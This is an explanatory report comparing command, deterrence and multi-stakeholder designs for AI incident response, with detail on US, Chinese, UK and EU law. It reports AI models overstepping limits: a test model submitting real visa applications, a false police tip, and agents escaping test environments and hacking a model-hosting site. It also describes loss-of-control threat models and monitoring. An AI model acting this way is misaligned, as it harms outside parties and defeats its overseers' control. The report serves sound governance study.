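# Institutions for AI incident response: hierarchical command, deterrence and multi-stakeholder bodies compared

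## What an AI incident response body does and three ways to organise one

AI incident response means noticing that an AI system has done harm or broken its limits, stopping it, and explaining what happened and why. Security teams have long done this for computer break-ins. The practice is newer for AI, and people still disagree about who should be in charge: one authority that gives orders, a government or company that threatens others with penalties, or a standing body that governments, companies and outside experts run together.

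In 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, had a test model fill in a practice copy of a US visa form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there (Hoefer, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, 2026). It filed 20 incomplete applications, one in May and nineteen in August (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip*, 2026). Anthropic disclosed the episode in October.

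The State Department processed none of the applications, so the harm was slight. But someone still needed to notice the May application before the other nineteen, have the authority to stop the tests, and explain the incident to the State Department. As far as the public record shows, all three jobs fell to Anthropic, whose test had gone wrong.

### What counts as an incident

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction causes harm or breaches a safety limit. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) also includes events that could have caused harm but didn't, and found no consensus definition as of July 2025.

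*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US agencies NIST (standards), NSA (electronic intelligence) and CISA (civilian cybersecurity), is the closest thing to an official vocabulary. Its full title uses "super intelligence", or SI, the US administration's official term for advanced AI since autumn 2026. The guidance defines a control incident as a significant action by an AI agent (a model with tools that let it act as well as answer) that nobody instructed and that breaches the operator's limits concerning the task or human oversight. If the agent was following an attacker's hidden instructions, known as a prompt injection, the action counts as instructed and is not a control incident.

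A control incident is caused by an AI system, whereas an ordinary cybersecurity incident targets a computer system. An incident can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's network. But an agent that moves money or operates a machine without permission has caused a control incident without a break-in, and a team that only looks for intruders could easily miss it.

The definition depends on whether anyone instructed the agent, which is often the last thing an investigator finds out. A rule that sends only control incidents to a certain body would therefore be hard to apply in the first hour. It seems safer to escalate an event based on what the agent did and determine the cause later. The agencies' wording also varies. The NSA (2026), announcing the guidance, described control incidents as significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent, while the joint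 text does not require real-world impacts and covers events that never affect an outside party. A duty officer working from the announcement might dismiss a case in which an agent escaped its restrictions but did nothing further.

A near-miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident but did not become one. Hoefer argues for recording near-misses because they can reveal what repeatedly comes close to failing, while an accident reveals what failed once.

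A crisis is harder to define. Wei and Heim note that incidents can escalate into emergencies or crises but don't elaborate. A workable definition is an incident that the people handling it can no longer manage, so that a higher or wider body must make high-stakes decisions quickly. The extreme case is loss of control, which *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) defines as a failure of human oversight to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. The border between incident and crisis is an escalation threshold, a written condition under which an event must go to the higher or wider body. Someone has to write and apply that condition. In *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, a humanitarian worker treats this as an institutional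 problem, asking who decides that an AI incident has become an international emergency and who keeps channels open between governments if normal communications fail.

### The response cycle, stage by stage

Wei and Heim give two reasons to plan for response even if prevention is better: according to normal accident theory, sufficiently complex systems eventually produce severe accidents, and checks before release may not catch everything. NIST's general model for computer incidents is a loop of detection, response and recovery, with lessons fed back into every part. The October guidance builds on this model and divides ten practices among five stages.

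The first stage, *prepare*, has two practices, which are designing technical controls and building readiness among staff. Most of the controls are familiar from computer security. An agent gets access only to what its task needs, runs where possible on infrastructure that the company discards after one use, and reaches any network through a monitored gateway. The advice to expect agents to frequently find and exploit weaknesses in these controls is less familiar. Companies should also write a control policy that pairs defined scenarios with responses, have software enforce it, and build a way to terminate an agent quickly. Staff readiness involves severity scores, drills, a channel for reports from outsiders, and independent auditors.

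The decision at this stage about what is serious enough to stop a system, and who may stop it, shapes all the later ones. A company can make it alone, a regulator can write it into a rule, or a joint body can agree on a common scale. For now, mostly companies decide, each using its own scale, because the agencies ask for severity scoring but still list severity scores among their areas for future work.

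To *detect* an incident, a company monitors for unexpected activity (practice three) and checks and secures the monitors themselves (practice four). Because the company holds the logs, it makes the first judgement about whether an odd signal is real, often using software. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, told Congress that frontier companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to watch models under test because there is so much data. Johnson also reports that the agencies caution against relying on AI monitors alone. Outsiders can also detect incidents. For example, a government office may receive a strange form that the developer doesn't know about. Wei and Heim expect information about AI incidents to be scattered among many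 such parties.

The *respond* stage includes halting the system. Practice five is to collect, retain and analyse evidence, and practice six is to mitigate and shut down the undesired activity. These can conflict, because cutting an agent off may end the best chance to see what it was doing. Good logs reduce this conflict by letting a responder stop the agent first and study its actions later. The power to halt the system could belong to an automatic rule, an engineer on duty, an executive or an official. Johnson reports that the agencies want company executives more personally involved in pausing and restarting projects, once they know the risks. That suits a decision about a whole training project, but automatic rules would have to stop an agent that is already inside someone else's network at night.

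*Recover* has one practice, the seventh, which is to verify and strengthen containment before the agent resumes. This requires deciding when the system is safe enough to restart. A developer loses time and money each day the system is paused, so it has a reason to judge its own fix sufficient. An auditor or regulator has less of this incentive but also knows the system less well.

The last three practices, which belong to *report*, are to coordinate with affected parties, notify government and share information publicly. They require someone to decide whom to tell, how soon and how much. One model from cybersecurity law is the US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, which Congress passed in 2022. The rule under it would give operators 72 hours to report a substantial cyber incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical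 infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). But the rule was still awaiting White House review in November 2026, Mascellino reports in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026). For AI, Hoefer writes that the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said in October that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and that it put Emil Michael, an under secretary of war, in charge of designing the process.

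How quickly an incident should be reported depends on the report's purpose. Healey (2026) argues in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?* that policymakers should tie reporting to public policy purposes, and this applies to AI incidents too. A warning to other companies can be rough but needs to arrive within hours, while a report that might support a fine can come later but must be accurate.

### Three designs

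Hierarchical command gives one authority at the top of a chain the power to order a response. Action starts when a report reaches someone with enough rank, or when an event meets a written threshold. The top authority may halt a system or delegate that power downwards in advance. Review comes from outside the chain, such as from a court, a legislature or an inspector. The chain can run inside a company as well as a state. Japan's AI Safety Institute, for example, addresses its incident response document both to chief AI officers and to the specialist teams that handle breaches. In a state example from June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national, including its own non-citizen employees, access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the company saw no choice but to disable the models for every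 user, and that it called the order a misunderstanding. One authority got two models switched off without anyone else's agreement, even for users the order did not cover. But export controls were not designed for AI incident response, so the case is better evidence of the reach of command than of how a purpose-built chain would perform.

Under deterrence with red lines, a government, an alliance or a regulator tries to influence other parties' choices by announcing forbidden acts and threatening a penalty or some counteraction if they occur. No one has to join an organisation. Crossing a line triggers the response, and the threatened party is supposed to stop itself beforehand to avoid the penalty. If the threat fails, the deterrer must carry it out or lose credibility. The design includes no reviewer unless the penalties run through courts or a treaty body.

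A multi-stakeholder prevention body is a permanent forum where governments, companies and outside experts share information and agree on precautions and responses. It acts on shared reports or when jointly agreed thresholds are crossed. It doesn't need its own authority to halt systems, because each member can stop the systems it controls, though members can sign contracts that give the body more authority. Members review one another, and the public can review the body through whatever it publishes. Some groundwork for such a body exists, as more than 400 people from government, industry, academia and elsewhere attended a May 2026 workshop on managing AI incidents. But NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists defining the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as work still to be done, and a response body would have to settle them.

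These are simplified types, and real arrangements mix them. In the October guidance, government agencies wrote the practices, companies hold the power to halt, outside auditors check the controls and government receives the reports. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) matches companies' frontier safety policies, which are their written rules for testing and handling dangerous capabilities, to the prevention and monitoring phases of China's official four-phase emergency framework. A state chain of command in China could therefore also depend on company work in the early phases.

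Deterrence in particular cannot work alone, because it needs a command chain or a shared body to detect that a line has been crossed and decide whether the evidence justifies the penalty. It is also limited in control incidents, because the threat is aimed at the company, which cannot stop an act it does not know about. A penalty can push the company to tighten its controls and improve its monitoring beforehand, but it can also make the company less willing to report what happened. Wei and Heim found that systems which serve both learning and accountability are rare in practice, since the prospect of a fine discourages the candid reports from which others would learn. They suggest separate systems for the two goals. Hoefer has the same worry about lawsuits, because a plaintiff could also use a frank account of what engineers knew and when.

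### Yardsticks

Responsiveness is the time from an event to its detection, notification and containment. A response body can measure it by recording four times: when the event happened, when someone noticed it, when the people who needed to know heard of it, and when the activity stopped or the damage was under control. The order can vary, since a good automatic rule contains an agent before any human has heard of the event.

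Another of Anthropic's disclosures shows why a single number is not enough to measure delay. A test model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. By Hoefer's account, Anthropic detected it in late September and told the department in early October. Most of the delay came before detection, so a law that cut the reporting deadline from 72 hours to 24 would have shortened a delay of more than two months by two days.

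Accountability is the duty to explain a decision to someone who can question it and impose consequences. A company that publishes a frank report is only partly accountable if its readers can neither demand further explanation nor impose consequences. The same test applies to an official who orders a halt.

The remaining criterion is error, which takes two forms. A missed incident is a real incident that the body does not act on. A false alarm is a halt or other emergency measure taken when there was no real incident. A body can usually reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other, so a low count of one means little without the count of the other.

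### What stress changes

A design that works in routine conditions may fail in an emergency, most obviously because there is less time to act. The FBI's *Decide Before the Warning Arrives* cites one security firm's figure that criminal intruders in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move beyond the first system they reached, and another firm's figure of 72 minutes to data theft in the fastest quarter of cases. Those intrusions were by people with automated tools, so the figures are only a loose guide to runaway agents. The FBI's advice is more applicable. It recommends settling in advance which protections act automatically, who may act without waiting, and which decisions stay with the person in charge. A shared body that has agreed its automatic responses beforehand could therefore act faster than a chain of command in which every halt waits for approval from the top.

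Information is also poor at the same moment. After several companies disclosed in summer 2026 that their models had escaped test environments, many of the companies' researchers thought that hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes might have occurred, Johnson reports. People who don't know within a factor of ten how common an event is will struggle to judge whether a particular alarm is routine. The stakes are high whichever way they err, because a needless halt cuts off customers and may discredit the next warning, while a missed incident may grow.

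### Kinds of evidence

No study appears to have tested all three designs against one another on AI incidents, so the case for any of them has to draw on several sources, each with different gaps.

| Kind of evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Laws, official plans and charters | Who holds which power on paper, and what deadlines apply | Whether anyone would use the power in time |
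| Game theory and formal models | What follows if the parties reason and err as the model assumes | Whether real parties do |
| Experiments and team studies | Cause and effect, because researchers vary the structure and hold the rest steady | Whether volunteers in a short task behave like officials and engineers in an emergency |
| Exercises and simulations | Where people hesitate, misread a threshold or find that nobody has authority | How often this would happen outside the script |
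| The record of other fields | How standing bodies performed over years, at real cost | How they would cope with an agent that acts by itself at machine speed |
| Reports of AI incidents | Actual delays and actual decisions | What another design would have done, and anything that nobody noticed or disclosed |

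## Laws and official plans: command by one authority

A chain of command needs legal power more than deterrence or a multi-stakeholder body does. A multi-stakeholder body can run on agreement, but an official who orders a company to switch off a model must be able to cite a legal basis for the order. Laws and official plans are therefore the first place to look. The useful questions for each jurisdiction are who is in charge, what triggers their involvement, what they may order, how soon a company must report an incident to them, and who reviews their decisions.

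As of early December 2026, governments had written many more duties to report AI incidents than powers to stop them. China has the most complete chain of command, but it built it for disasters and epidemics and is still adding AI to it. The European Union can have a model taken off the market, but through a regulatory procedure that wasn't designed for emergencies. The United States has a task force of senior officials with no legal powers of its own, and the United Kingdom is still writing its plan.

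### United States: senior officials with borrowed powers

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026. Its heads are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection and competition agency, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). Clayton is the chair. The other leaders are Scott Kupor and Emil Michael. Michael is a vice chair and the under secretary of war responsible for the incident reporting process.

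The Force has no statutory authority, as Stan (2026) noted in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, so it can't legally compel anyone to do anything. Its leaders have powers only through their own offices. Ferguson's commission, for instance, can sue companies over unfair or deceptive practices. To get a model switched off, the Force would have to persuade an agency to act under a law that Congress wrote for another purpose, and the company could argue in court that the law didn't apply. The Commerce Department's export-control order in June shows that a company may comply first and argue later. Still, this is an unreliable basis for an emergency procedure, because nobody can be sure in advance which law will fit the next incident.

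*White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the Force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter, which started a 120-day clock. The 120 days end in mid-February 2027. The members also asked the president's science advisers for a report. It is to cover the protection of computer networks and essential services, biological dangers and technology with both civilian and military uses, and "model control and accountability", which is the closest of these subjects to incident response. *Trump's Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense* (Wasinger and Yang, 2026) says the Force's recommendations will reportedly cover how companies report AI incidents and how Washington should respond to them. So for now, a large part of the Force's job is to advise on who should command.

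The reporting channel is further along. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael is to build a system that gives the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its restrictions). The Force's leaders told AI companies that late notification, inadequate fixes and a failure to take responsibility "will not be tolerated". They named no penalty in that warning, and by the White House's account the first meeting didn't discuss any new laws or rules. A company that depends on the government's goodwill may well report incidents anyway, but without a rule it decides for itself what counts as an incident and when it knew enough to have to report one.

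It isn't clear that the Force intends to command. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, expects it to issue voluntary guidance while six large AI companies set up a joint organisation to regulate themselves, including on incident response. He expects the Force then to consider whether the government needs new executive or legislative powers to oversee that organisation. Clayton knows this model because he once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the brokerage industry's own regulator.

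Nobody has a clear duty to review the Force's decisions. Congress can call the Force's leaders to testify, and courts can review what an agency does at the Force's request. But if the Force's advice or pressure leads a company to keep a model running or shut it down, a court may have nothing to review.

### China: a disaster system that now includes AI

China has had a national framework for emergencies since the early 2000s and has recently been adding AI to it, as Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) describe in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. The Emergency Response Law divides emergency management into prevention, monitoring, rescue and rebuilding, and officials have used these four phases for natural disasters, severe accidents and public health incidents. In February 2025 a new National Emergency Response Plan put AI security incidents on the same monitoring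 list as earthquakes and infectious diseases. Two months later President Xi Jinping told a Politburo study session that China should establish systems for technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response for AI.

The law puts higher levels of government in command of more serious emergencies, with the State Council, China's cabinet, at the top. An official who receives a grave report therefore knows that someone is in charge, whereas the American arrangement leaves that question open.

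The instructions specific to AI come from TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity. In September 2025 it issued an emergency response guide for generative AI services, which sorts incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. The severity levels can serve as escalation thresholds if each is tied to an office that must be notified. TC260 also recommends that AI providers automatically monitor their models' inputs and outputs in real time, act quickly when they find an emergency, and assess their own response afterwards. So even in a state-led system, the company responds first and conducts the first review of its response.

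Chinese regulators have more formal power before a model's release than during an incident. Under rules in force since August 2023, a provider whose public-facing model could influence public opinion or mobilise people has to register the model and pass a security assessment, so a regulator can keep a model off the market by failing it in the assessment. But a model that passes may still cause an incident months later, and the assessment deals mostly with other matters, such as discrimination, individual rights and whether the model upholds "core socialist values".

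Zhang and colleagues conclude that China's rules mainly target harmful content and security problems, and that its preparation for catastrophes remains underdeveloped. They want regulators to require frontier safety policies and tests for catastrophic risks. In their analogy, these requirements are closer to a fire-resistant building code than to a fire escape. They would strengthen the first two phases but would not specify how a chain of command would work once an AI system was out of control.

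China's experience with disasters suggests that a government can prepare a chain of command long before it knows what the next emergency will be. It doesn't show that officials would act fast enough in an emergency with no fixed location. A local government is plainly responsible for a flood in its area, but an AI agent may run in one province, do damage in another, and leave copies of itself abroad.

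### United Kingdom: a plan in progress and no power to halt

On 12 October 2026 the UK's AI minister told Parliament that the government was setting up a specialist capability to respond to major incidents involving AI agents. Its jobs are to establish quickly what has gone wrong, contain the risks and support the people affected (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). The same day, the Cabinet Office warned in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that a major incident involving agents could unfold faster and spread wider than the incidents governments are designed to handle.

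The plans are at an early stage. The government is developing them with the National Cyber Security Centre, the department for digital and culture, and the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models. A separate AI Taskforce under Lord Vallance leads the government's wider AI work and reports directly to the prime minister. But Narayan didn't say who would lead the response to an incident, what would trigger it or whether anyone could order a company to stop.

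Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, had already asked about this in early September. She wrote to Narayan about the OpenAI agents that had escaped their test limits in July and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. In the letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she asked what reporting requirements applied to such an incident and whether the minister thought them adequate.

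*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published in November by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety, including the absence of mandatory incident reporting and of any power to restrict or halt deployment. AISI is not a regulator and depends on companies' voluntary cooperation, which doesn't guarantee that a company will disclose an incident or act when AISI judges a model less safe than the company does. The second problem is harder to solve. Voluntary cooperation works well enough when AISI and the company agree on what the evidence shows, so the power to halt deployment matters mainly when they disagree.

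Narayan is considering changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, now in the House of Lords, that would cover AI incidents and the reporting of near-misses. The changes could close part of the reporting gap for essential services such as hospitals and water supply, but they wouldn't by themselves create a power to halt a model.

Any halt power would also have limits. As the committee notes, firms in the United States and China develop most of the advanced models, outside the UK's jurisdiction. Many of the Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them, and they are difficult to control after release. A British order could stop a hospital in Leeds from using a model, but not stop a training run in California or recall files that thousands of people have already copied.

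The UK also lacks an obvious single authority to give such an order. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that many regulators deal with some AI harms but no single body coordinates them. The committee was concerned with discrimination, privacy and redress, which usually develop over months. The same gap would do more damage in an emergency, when several regulators might spend the first hours working out which of them should handle the incident.

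### How soon companies must report

Reporting rules are the most developed part of the law. They determine when a commander can start to act, at least on incidents that the government doesn't discover for itself. Zhang and colleagues compare the EU's approach with new laws in California and New York, and the deadlines turn out to differ a good deal:

| Rule | Event | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
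| California, SB 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | In force since January 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | Other critical safety incidents | 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Safety incidents | 72 hours | Signed in December 2025 |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Voluntary route to meeting a binding duty |
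| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | Voluntary route to meeting a binding duty |
| US Super Intelligence Force | AI incidents | "Immediately" | Demand without a statute behind it |

Under the EU's AI Act, companies that provide the most powerful general-purpose models have to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, and where appropriate to national authorities, without undue delay. The Code of Practice of July 2025 sets deadlines in days for these reports. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show another way of meeting the same duty.

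Under the Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This should reduce the fear of penalties that makes companies less candid, but it can't remove it, because the office that receives the report also enforces the Act. The Commission can fine a company that refuses its request to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Of the powers in this section, this comes closest to a written authority to halt a released model. But the Commission may begin with a structured dialogue, which suits a dispute over compliance better than an agent already inside someone's network. Taking a model off the market also does little about one still in testing, as the model that filed the visa applications was.

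California's law requires a developer that discovers an imminent danger to life to tell whichever police or public safety agency suits the case, while other critical incidents can be reported more slowly to the state's Office of Emergency Services. An urgent warning should reach someone who can send help, although a police duty desk may not know what to do with a report about an AI model's behavior. The state can seek civil penalties from companies that break the law, but it can't use the law to order a shutdown.

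Both the Californian and European deadlines start when the company learns of the incident. They don't limit how long the company may take to notice it, and noticing accounted for most of the delay in the case of the false tip to the Philadelphia police. A short deadline could also give a company a reason not to look hard for incidents. The laws counter this indirectly by requiring companies to publish or maintain safety frameworks that describe how they assess dangerous capabilities.

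States set the binding deadlines for American companies, while the political pressure comes from the federal government. Zhang and colleagues note that, despite an executive order of December 2025, generally only an act of Congress could override such state laws. A developer with a serious incident may be legally required to report it to California and asked to report it to the Force, but neither clearly has the power to make the developer switch the model off.

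### Plans for a loss of control

Such laws assume that the company can still stop its system, but researchers have also begun to plan for cases in which it can't. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) deals with AI systems that operate outside anyone's control, where regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. If it is impossible, no response plan will help, and only work done beforehand is useful. The paper's plan therefore concentrates on the extremely costly cases, which it divides by cause.

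In an *adversarial* loss of control, an AI system deliberately works against the people trying to contain it. In an *accidental* one, the trouble comes from how systems interact, for example when many agents compete for computing power or money faster than humans can intervene. Gruetzemacher gives the two cases different kinds of authority. Accidental incidents call for circuit-breakers, which are automatic cut-offs set in advance, like the rules that halt trading when share prices plunge. Adversarial incidents call for escalating steps that people deliberately authorise, because an intelligent opponent will adapt to whatever they do.

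The measures come in three classes of severity. Class 0 includes automatic kill switches, closer monitoring and the isolation of particular systems, measures that a company can mostly carry out on its own premises. Class 1 involves shutting down networks or denying computing power across a country. No AI company could do this alone, so a government has to decide. Class 2 includes cutting off power and industrial production, or disconnecting infrastructure across borders. At this level, even a national commander lacks sufficient authority, since Gruetzemacher expects a global incident to require either coordination between states or violations of other states' sovereignty.

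Gruetzemacher wants national security-level authorisation for the escalating steps but thinks governments and companies can install circuit-breakers now with fairly little political difficulty. This division seems sensible. Someone with authority still has to decide what trips a circuit-breaker, but they can do so before an incident, when there is time to consult.

Once responders have contained a system, they have to remove the threat before they relax the containment. Otherwise the threat could return, and an adversarial system might have left dormant copies on other devices. The harm from the shutdown grows by the hour, but the person in charge may never have conclusive evidence that it is safe to lift. Gruetzemacher warns that losing digital infrastructure could break supply chains, and that losing power could cut off life support. The plan therefore recommends investing in food, medicine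 and power supplies beforehand, partly because leaders are more likely to authorise a drastic measure if they know the country can survive it.

In Gruetzemacher's summary, two earlier plans from RAND, an American research organisation, put less weight on a single commander. In one, Somani and colleagues emphasise how ready organisations are and how well the parties coordinate. In the other, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) argue that planning is urgent and outline the institutions it would need. Scale may explain the difference. Coordination is reasonable when several companies can contain an incident between them, but it is much harder to imagine a committee deciding to turn off a national power grid.

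The weakest part of Gruetzemacher's plan is that it leaves out how responders would detect and verify a loss of control, on the grounds that a response should still work if detection and verification work poorly. This is plausible for a circuit-breaker that resets quickly, because a false alarm would do little harm, but not for Class 2, where the response to a false alarm would itself be a catastrophe. To choose which kind of response to use, responders would also have to judge whether the system was acting deliberately, which investigators may not learn until late. The official definition of a control incident has a similar problem.

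### The case for one commander

The official documents support three arguments for command, though not equally well.

The best-supported argument for command by one authority is its legal power. A company can refuse a request, and the UK committee's account of AISI shows how much can depend on the company's consent. A legal order also applies to companies that would never join a shared body. This matters most when a halt is expensive, because the companies with the most to lose are the least likely to volunteer.

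There is also a good argument for having one person decide, because somebody has to settle disagreements between agencies and the public has to know whom to blame. When ten bodies share a decision, each can say it was waiting for the others. The British committees' findings partly support this, since the UK has many regulators, no coordinator and no power to order a halt. The documents show where a gap exists, but they can't show that a single commander would have filled it well.

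Command by one authority can be slow, which greatly weakens the argument from speed. Unless the authority at the top has delegated power or set automatic rules beforehand, a report has to go up the chain and an order has to come back down, and each level may want to check the facts before passing them on. None of the laws above sets a deadline for the official who receives a report to decide what to do, so a company could meet California's 24-hour deadline and then wait a week for an answer.

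### What a commander needs besides authority

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest case that authority alone is not enough. It distinguishes technical control, which is whether anyone can monitor and stop a system, from institutional control, which is whether particular people are in a position to decide to stop it. Those people need information, authority, independence and time. A law can grant authority fairly directly, but the other three are harder to legislate.

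An authority that can order a halt within minutes may still act months late if it lacks information. In the OpenAI case, company engineers with full access to the systems saw some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May, but nobody grasped its wider significance until an audit in July. An official in Washington or London, relying on what the company chose to report, would probably have understood it even later.

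A company that checks its own product has an interest in the result. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX, where the American regulator let the manufacturer check its own aircraft and two crashes killed 346 people. A government isn't neutral either, because it may buy the models, tax the companies that make them and want to stay ahead of other countries. The Super Intelligence Force belongs to an administration that wants the United States to lead in AI, so it could face pressure both to overlook a real incident and to make an example of an unpopular company.

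Authority can fail if nobody uses it. FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, had broad powers over the bank Credit Suisse and had raised concerns for years, but it never used its strongest power, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. The laws described above could fail in the same way, because people may not dare to use a power to halt that no one has used or rehearsed. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore ask companies to show that they have tested their own power to halt under independent observation, or to admit that they haven't.

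An alternative proposal would move power closer to AI development by placing an independent supervisor inside each leading AI company, with an employee's access to its systems. The companies would pay for supervisors through a common fund, so that no company could cut off its own supervisor's funding. A supervisor with a concern would take it to a named senior person, then to the company's board, then to an outside body, with a time limit at every step. The final step would carry the power to stop any action on a short published list: starting a training run above a certain size, releasing a model above a certain level of capability, or letting agents operate outside a sealed test environment.

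This is still command in one sense, because a single person can give a binding no. But that person has narrow power and sees the work up close, whereas the head of a national task force has broad power and a more distant view. The paper also borrows an idea from rocket launches, in which each station reports in turn and one "no-go" holds the launch. Such a rule makes it easy to stop and hard to start, which suits a training run or a release, where waiting is usually safe. It suits a running hospital system less well, because stopping the system can itself cause harm.

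Defenders of central command can reasonably reply that a supervisor inside a company depends on it for access and often for expertise, and may hope to work there one day. A supervisor also sees only one company, while an official who receives reports from all of them might notice that three small oddities at different companies have the same cause. And no supervisor could shut down a network or protect a power grid, so the more severe measures in Gruetzemacher's plan would need a government anyway.

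Rosenbacke and colleagues concede much of this. They accept that their rules would reduce a supervisor's dependence and make it easier to see, but would not end it. They also acknowledge that heavy personal blame would push people towards whichever decision is easiest to defend, and that a stop threshold can be set so low that it disrupts safe work or so high that it lets danger through. They say that none of the theories they draw on shows that their measures would work. Three of them also work on tools for the kind of decision review they recommend, so they have an interest in its adoption.

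Some of their proposed rules would improve a government chain of command just as well. An emergency stop would be short, and only an independent body could extend it. The company could appeal quickly. Every override and every decision *not* to act would be recorded with a name and a reason, so a later reviewer could find missed incidents as well as false alarms. A commander could then act on poor information, because someone else would have to review the evidence soon afterwards. These rules don't help when a system acts faster than any person can respond. For that case, the authors propose treating the decision to let the system run as irreversible, so that two people have to approve it beforehand.

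They would start with a contract between the companies and the supervisor, since this doesn't require waiting for a legislature. But a contract binds only the companies that sign it, and a company that could lose years of work to a stop might withdraw or move the work abroad. They therefore expect supervision to need a statute eventually, with licences, compulsory reporting and sanctions.

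## Charters and proposals: bodies shared by governments, companies and outside experts

A shared body binds only those who agree to it, as a supervisor's contract does. As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have built a complete one for AI incidents. Some companies have agreed to share information, six have signed an accord with the White House, and NIST has published the results of a large workshop. Proposals for what should come next are much more detailed than anything in operation.

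### How a shared body would work

Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that AI companies have hardly planned how to work with other companies, infrastructure operators and governments once prevention has failed. They would therefore have the most important conversations for the first time during a crisis. Mengesha proposes borrowing three practices from nuclear safety, public health and infrastructure protection: advance commitments to notify and coordinate, compatible procedures, and a permanent forum.

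Suppose a company discovers that one of its agents has copied itself onto a cloud provider's servers and is doing nothing visible there. Mengesha gives a similar example of an event for which current company policies have no explicit trigger.

The company would first tell the other members about the agent, within a deadline it accepted when it joined. This rule is modelled on the International Health Regulations, which require states to report warning signs within a set time even if they are unsure what they have found. All the members would then know about the agent, and each would know that the others knew.

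Next, they would grade the event on a common severity scale. The International Atomic Energy Agency provides one for nuclear incidents, so officials in other countries can understand a report without asking what its terms mean. An AI scale will be harder to write because AI incidents are harder to classify than reactor accidents. A runaway agent could start as a computer security problem and end by disabling a biology laboratory's safety procedures.

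If the grade passed an escalation threshold, a standing forum would meet. In American infrastructure protection, a lead federal agency for each sector similarly brings owners and operators together through permanent channels. In the case of the copied agent, the cloud provider would already be a member, and the developer would know whom to call.

Each member would then carry out its part of a prepared procedure. The developer might cancel the agent's passwords while the provider froze the copy and saved its logs, and a government agency could warn other providers.

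This only works if members know one another's plans. Mengesha therefore proposes a Scenario Response Registry. An independent panel with rotating members would write a library of scenarios. For each one, AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file the threshold at which they would act, what they would do, what resources they had set aside, and how they would get from a warning sign to a decision. A public authority would compare the filings and look for gaps. It might find that two developers expect the cloud provider to cut off an escaped agent, while the provider plans to wait for a court order.

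Companies could file plans that they don't intend to follow. Mengesha suggests that they post a bond, which they would lose if the trigger they had declared occurred and they did not act. Better plans could also earn a company lighter regulation, public computing power or government contracts. But a first version would need only some scenarios, willing participants, a reviewer and regular tabletop exercises, in which people talk through an imaginary emergency.

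The evidence that a registry would help is indirect. Mengesha cites experiments modelled on climate negotiations, in which players must jointly contribute enough to avoid a catastrophe. When players didn't know the threshold for catastrophe, cooperation collapsed, even among those who wanted it and understood the stakes. Mengesha attributes this to doubt about what the others would do. A registry would reduce that doubt, but companies still wouldn't know where the danger begins, so they could file excellent plans and still disagree about when to use them.

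### What exists so far

The oldest arrangement is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The agreement covers part of the notification step, but governments and outside experts are not members of the Forum.

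Competitors that share information also risk breaching antitrust law. Participants in the Athens Roundtable, a conference on AI and the rule of law, suggested that governments create a legal safe harbour for sharing safety information, possibly through the Forum, according to The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*.

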